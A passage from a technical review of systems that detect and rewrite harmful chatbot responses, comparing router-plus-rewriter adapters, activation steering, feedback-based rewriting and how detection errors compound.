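The training triples came from BeaverTails, SafeRLHF and HarmfulQA, and many of the corrections are independent safe answers rather than edits. Because the six harm types don't match the categories in those datasets, Campbell and colleagues had another guard model, Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, relabel every response. The new labels allow only one category per response, whereas BeaverTails' crowdworkers could tick several.

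The relabelling also seems to leave ordinary harmless answers out of the "no harm" class, in both the training and the test data. Every response in the triples came from the unsafe side of a pair, so under this procedure a "no harm" label means that Granite Guardian disagreed with the original dataset. Ordinary harmless answers make up most of what a chatbot writes, so the results are weak evidence of how often the router would send a good answer to be rewritten.

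### How well does it route and rewrite?

The router's weighted average F1 is above 80% on all three datasets, even with the 2-billion-parameter model. For comparison, Campbell and colleagues asked several models of up to 12 billion parameters to score each class from 0 to 1, and took the class with the highest score as the answer. Only Gemma 12B did about as well as the router, and only on SafeRLHF and HarmfulQA. Adding an example of each harm to the prompt made most of these models worse.

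That is a good result for a small model, but the F1 measures agreement with Granite Guardian. The router was trained on thousands of Granite Guardian's labels and the prompted models weren't, so some of its lead may come from reproducing Granite Guardian's labeling patterns. Rare harms also have little effect on the weighted average.

To test the rewriters, two judge models compared each corrected response with the original. The win rates below are averages over the six harms and both judges, calculated from the published results.

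| System | BeaverTails, 2B | BeaverTails, 8B | SafeRLHF, 2B | SafeRLHF, 8B | HarmfulQA, 2B | HarmfulQA, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite with an instruction, no adapter | 93% | 92% | 96% | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| Rewriters without the router | 93% | 93% | 96% | 96% | 97% | 98% |
| Trained router | 85% | 78% | 91% | 88% | 97% | 98% |
| Joint trained router | 77% | 79% | 80% | 85% | 96% | 98% |
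| Cold start | 80% | 79% | 81% | 79% | 97% | 98% |

Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that the trained rewriters win no more often than the same Granite models given only an instruction to correct the response. This weakens the case for six rewriting adapters, because an instruction placed after the conversation can also reuse the KV cache. The adapters may be better in ways that a win rate doesn't measure, and the scores are so high that there is little room to show an improvement.

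Adding the router lowers the win rate on BeaverTails by 8 points for the smaller model and 15 for the larger one. The win rate also falls on SafeRLHF, but not on HarmfulQA. The router probably sends some responses to the wrong rewriter and leaves some harmful ones unchanged, but the published figures don't separate these errors. In the worst case, the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate for sexual content on BeaverTails falls from 81% to 49% with Llama as the judge.

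Training the parts together didn't help. On SafeRLHF, both joint methods did worse than the frozen rewriters, possibly because misrouted examples made the rewriters less specialised. Developers who want to add a rewriter from elsewhere can therefore leave it frozen and retrain only the router.

Small differences in the rates for a single harm mean little. The rates for sexual content in HarmfulQA suggest a test set of only about 15 responses, so one response would change the rate by about 7 percentage points.

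### How much faster is it?

Campbell and colleagues timed the 2-billion-parameter model on an RTX 3070, a consumer GPU with 8 gigabytes of memory. They ran five-turn conversations and called the router and a rewriter on every turn. The time to the first word increased with ordinary LoRA as the conversation grew, but stayed constant with activated adapters.

They also expect the system to be 7 to 20 times faster than ordinary LoRA, but that range comes from earlier measurements by Greenewald and colleagues, whose adapters wrote only 16 tokens. A rewriter writes far more. If reading the conversation takes half a second and writing a 300-token correction takes six seconds, ordinary LoRA, which reads the conversation twice, finishes in seven seconds and activated LoRA in about six. That 14% reduction in waiting time is useful but much smaller than a sevenfold speed-up would give.

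### What happens to the second harm?

Suppose a user asks what to do about a noisy neighbour, and the chatbot replies, "People of her religion never respect anyone. Threaten to smash her windows. You could also keep a diary of the noise and show it to the council." The router scores the response 0.55 for violence and 0.43 for social bias, so it sends the response to the violence rewriter.

If that rewriter makes small edits, it removes the threat and leaves the insult, but if it writes a new answer, it probably removes both, along with the good advice about the diary. Campbell and colleagues' rewriters learned largely from independent answers that were safe in every respect, so they may often remove a second harm by accident. The win rates can't confirm this because the judges compared responses only on the labelled harm. Scoring every correction on all six harms would be a simple way to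 check.

*When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026) describes the same dilemma for toxic text in general. A local edit can remove an offensive word but keep the harmful claim, while a complete rewrite can change the writer's position more than necessary. Even an edit that keeps most of the words can reverse the text's argument, so similarity to the original doesn't guarantee a good correction.

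Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, found enough responses with several harms in BeaverTails to build three test sets of 200, with two, three and four harms per response, counting only seven broad categories. They found 28 responses with five. Campbell and colleagues list the single-harm limit among their system's weaknesses and leave combining rewriters to future work.

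### Could several rewriters work on the same response?

The obvious way to handle several harms is to run one rewriter after another, as Ngweta and colleagues' system does. But rewriters with conflicting goals can undo each other's changes, as happened in their simulation.

Program repair has a similar problem. *Why, Where, How* (2026) describes a system that corrects database queries one error at a time. Before each correction, it locates the error again, because an earlier change may have moved or removed the relevant text. It edits existing parts before inserting new ones or restructuring the query. A later edit can still undo an earlier repair. A sequence of harm rewriters could use the same order, removing the threat and the insult first and adding any warning last.

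Running rewriters in sequence also takes longer. If each correction has 300 tokens and takes six seconds to write, three rewriters take 18 seconds. Activated LoRA doesn't help much, because most of the delay comes from writing the answer three times.

Small failure rates also add up. If each rewriter removes its own harm 95% of the time and their failures are independent, the three together fully correct only 86% of responses that contain all three harms. The later rewriters may succeed less often than 95%, because they trained on raw harmful responses and now receive partly corrected ones.

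A single rewriter could take a list of all the detected harms and address them together in one correction, with no later step to undo its work. This seems the most promising approach for ordinary responses, but it needs a multi-label detector and training examples with several labels. BeaverTails' original labels could supply those examples. Campbell and colleagues' experiments don't cover this design. IBM's harm-correction adapter would be a natural starting point, but it takes the definition of only one risk at a time.

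A developer could instead combine the adapters' weights. For the reply about the neighbour, the model could use

W + ½B₁A₁ + ½B₂A₂

where the two corrections come from the violence and bias rewriters. Both adapters have the same job of writing a safer response, so averaging them makes more sense than averaging a guard and a rewriter. But each would act at only part of its strength, and the more rewriters there are, the smaller each one's share. The safety adapter that Gudipudi and colleagues combined with a task adapter worked well at a weight of 0.4 but poorly at 0.3. If rewriters behave similarly, two at half strength might be enough, while three at a third each might not. Each of Campbell and colleagues' rewriters also responds to its own trigger, and none of them has learned what to do when another is active. They haven't tested averaged rewriters either.

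### Feedback on several qualities at once

Another approach is to rewrite a response based on its scores for several qualities. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) uses eight: fairness, safety, reliability, transparency, privacy, accountability, inclusivity and user impact. It scores each from 0 to 10 and explains any problems. While the overall score is below 7, a model rewrites the response using this feedback, up to three times.

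They collected 4,276 answers from four commercial chatbots, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found 426 that scored below 7. They tried three ways to repair those answers. A language model also rated, from 1 to 5, how useful the answers were, and the originals averaged 4.70.

| Repair method | Reached the target on all eight qualities | Reached it on five "fixable" qualities | Usefulness |
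|---|---|---|---|
| The same chatbot tries again without feedback | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| The same chatbot rewrites with feedback | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |
| A separate safety-tuned model rewrites with feedback | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |

Verma and colleagues emphasise the difference between 49.1% and 96.9%, but those methods use different models as well as different instructions. The first two rows test feedback better because they use the same chatbot. In those rows, feedback adds 11 points on all eight qualities and 7 points on the fixable ones. The separate model reaches the target far more often but makes the answers 22% less useful, so it may be improving its safety score by leaving out detail.

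Verma and colleagues also found that improving an answer on one measure can worsen it on another. When the chatbots rewrote their own answers, 169 answers still missed the target, and 21 of those were worse than before. Accountability scores tended to fall while safety and privacy scores rose. Repeating the rewrite is therefore safe only if the system keeps the best version instead of the last one.

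This is the most direct test here of repairing several faults together, but few of the faults were harms. Only 0.9% of all answers failed on safety and 3.3% on fairness, compared with 93% on transparency. Of the 426 low-scoring answers, 175 were computer code. Verma and colleagues were also testing their own product, and the same scorer wrote the feedback for the rewriter and measured success. They say human evaluation is still needed.

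### A set action for each category

Some responses don't need a rewriter at all. Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, propose choosing a fixed action for each category. Their formula is

p(r | x, y) = Σ_c p(c | x, y) · 1[r = a_c(y)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the original response and r is what the user receives. The guard assigns a probability to each category c, and a_c(y) is the action for that category. The term in square brackets equals 1 if r is the result of that action and 0 otherwise. In the paper's example, the system shows a safe response unchanged, rewrites a subtly toxic one, replaces a false claim with "I do not know the answer", and refuses in all other unsafe cases.

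This would reserve the rewriters for responses they can improve. It also fits the evidence on factual errors, which small rewriters handle badly. But the probabilities in the formula add up to 1, so each response still has exactly one category. To deal with several harms, an operator would need an order of priority. The simplest rule is to use the strictest action that applies, so a response containing both an insult and instructions for a weapon is replaced with a refusal. This is safe but discards any useful content.

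Alfarra and colleagues at Qualcomm present this as an extension but don't test it. Their experiments use only safe and unsafe labels, with a refusal for every unsafe response. They aimed to train small language models for phones to imitate a chatbot combined with a guard, without running the guard. They used soft prompts, which are trained vectors placed before the user's text, and found that these improved safety more than LoRA did.

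That comparison is weak evidence about the adapters in a rewriting system. It gave LoRA only as many weights as 100 soft prompts, or about 300,000 on the largest model tested, while a rank-32 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B can have 19 million. Its adapters were also meant to prevent harmful answers rather than correct them.

### Steering against several harms

The best evidence on combining treatments for different harms comes from activation steering, which changes a model's internal state while it processes a prompt. For each of seven harms, Wang and colleagues' method, CAM-Steer, averages the model's internal states over 200 examples labelled with that harm and over 200 safe examples. The difference between the two averages gives a direction towards safer answers.

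For a new prompt, let z be the internal state, scaled to a length of 1. The method compares it with the unsafe average u_k and the safe average s_k for harm k, scaled in the same way:

m_k = z·u_k − z·s_k

It converts m_k to a risk score w_k between 0 and 1, calibrated so that about 95% of safe examples get 0 and half of the unsafe ones get 1. It then adds up the safety directions, each multiplied by its risk score, and rotates the internal state towards the result. The angle is

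θ = max(w) × Σ_k w_kφ_k / Σ_k w_k

where φ_k is the largest angle allowed for harm k. On Llama 3.1 8B, the limit is 30° for hate and 22.5° for violence. If a prompt has a risk of 0.8 for hate and 0.4 for violence, the model's state rotates by 22°, mostly in the direction for hate. A system that picked a single harm would ignore the violence completely.

The table gives the share of prompts that received a safe answer from Qwen3-8B, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini.

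| Number of harms | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 81.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 92.9% |
| CAM-Steer | 86.5% | 91.0% | 88.5% | 92.9% |

In total, CAM-Steer led to safe answers for 35 more of the 628 prompts. It led to ten more safe answers than SafeSteer, an earlier method, even though SafeSteer was given the correct categories.

Combining several directions seems to help only a little. When Wang and colleagues used only the direction for the highest-risk harm, the share of safe answers fell by 0.7 points on Qwen, 2.1 on Llama and 0.2 on Gemma. They compared the two on the general test set, where they had sampled each prompt for one category, so the benefit could be larger for prompts with several harms.

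The prompts with several harms may also be simpler than their labels suggest. BeaverTails' crowdworkers labelled pairs of prompts and responses, but CAM-Steer's tests used only the prompts, so some of the labelled harms may have been only in the responses. Without steering, the model was no less safe on prompts labelled with more harms. One refusal deals with any number of harms, whereas a rewriter has to remove each one and keep the rest of the response.

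One of Wang and colleagues' examples shows how a partial defence can fail. When a user asked about suicide with a firearm, two other steering methods produced answers that began with crisis support but then gave information about how lethal gunshots are. CAM-Steer's answer gave support without that information.

CAM-Steer acts once, on the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to answer, so it doesn't rewrite a finished response. A developer could use the same idea to weight several rewriting adapters by the risk of each harm, but that would be a new experiment.

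### How do detection errors affect the final result?

A rewriter can't correct a response it never receives. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 responses, of which 50 are harmful. The detector has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and the rewriter succeeds 95% of the time.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to the rewriter | 45 | 47.5 |
| Shown unchanged | 5 | 902.5 |

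The rewriter fails on about 2 of the 45 harmful responses it receives, and the detector missed 5, so about 7 reach users. The system removes 85.5% of harmful responses, which is less than either part's success rate because the rates multiply (0.90 × 0.95). A perfect rewriter would still leave 5 harmful responses. Raising the detector's recall from 90% to 95% would also leave about 5, so in this example it makes sense to improve detection first.

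The detector also sends about 48 harmless responses for rewriting, more than half of all the responses it sends. At the rates that Azmat and colleagues measured on BeaverTails, Aligner would change about 15 of them, and Ngweta and colleagues' ethical rewriter would change nearly all.

A system with several rewriters can also choose the wrong one. Suppose the router chooses the right rewriter for 80% of detected harmful responses, and the wrong rewriter still succeeds half the time. Rewriting then succeeds 86% of the time instead of 95%, and about 11 harmful responses remain instead of 7. If 10 of the detected responses also contain a second harm, and rewriting leaves the second harm in place half the time, up to 5 more would remain.

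### What does a second check add?

An operator can run the detector again on each rewritten response, which adds 92.5 checks in the example with one rewriter. If the detector's recall is still 90%, it catches about 2 of the 2.25 failed corrections, leaving about 5 harmful responses instead of 7. It also flags about 4.5 safe rewrites by mistake. For each flagged rewrite, the operator has to decide whether to refuse, try again or show the original. More than two thirds of the flagged rewrites are safe.

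The actual gain is likely to be smaller. A failed correction may contain only a mild or hidden version of the original harm, which is harder to detect. The detector may also miss the same harms as the rewriter if they share a base model. If the detector's recall on failed corrections is only 50%, the second check catches about one response.

Checking the rewrites can't help with the 5 harmful responses that the detector missed. To catch those, the operator would need a different detector to check the 907.5 responses that the first one passed, since the first would normally give the same answers again. If the second detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would find 4.5 of the 5, but it would also send another 45 harmless responses for rewriting.

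With activated LoRA, the second check needs little extra computation. The base model would have to read the rewritten response anyway before answering the user's next message, and it can reuse the cache from the check. The user has to wait for the check to finish before seeing the rewritten response, so the system can't display it word by word as it is generated.

A second harm check still can't detect that the rewriter has deleted good advice. The operator would need to compare the correction with the original to detect this, and to show the original when the first flag turns out to be a mistake.
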